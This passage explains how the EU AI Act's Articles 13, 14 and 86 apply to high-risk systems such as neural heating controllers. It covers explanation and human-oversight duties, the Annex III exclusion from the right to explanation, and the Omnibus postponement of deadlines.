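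For systems that do count as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions for the organisation that uses the system, including, "where applicable", information that helps to explain and interpret its output. The duties on the *Article 14* page are closer to what the heating study would measure. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as appropriate and proportionate. Neither article names a method of explanation or a score that operators must reach, so an owner cannot assume that a feature attribution or a printed tree would be enough.

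Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. But it excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, so a household that lost its heating because of such a system could not use the article to demand an explanation. The exclusion does not affect the duties in Articles 13 and 14.

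None of these duties applies yet to systems in Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An owner who retrains a neural controller every summer would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.
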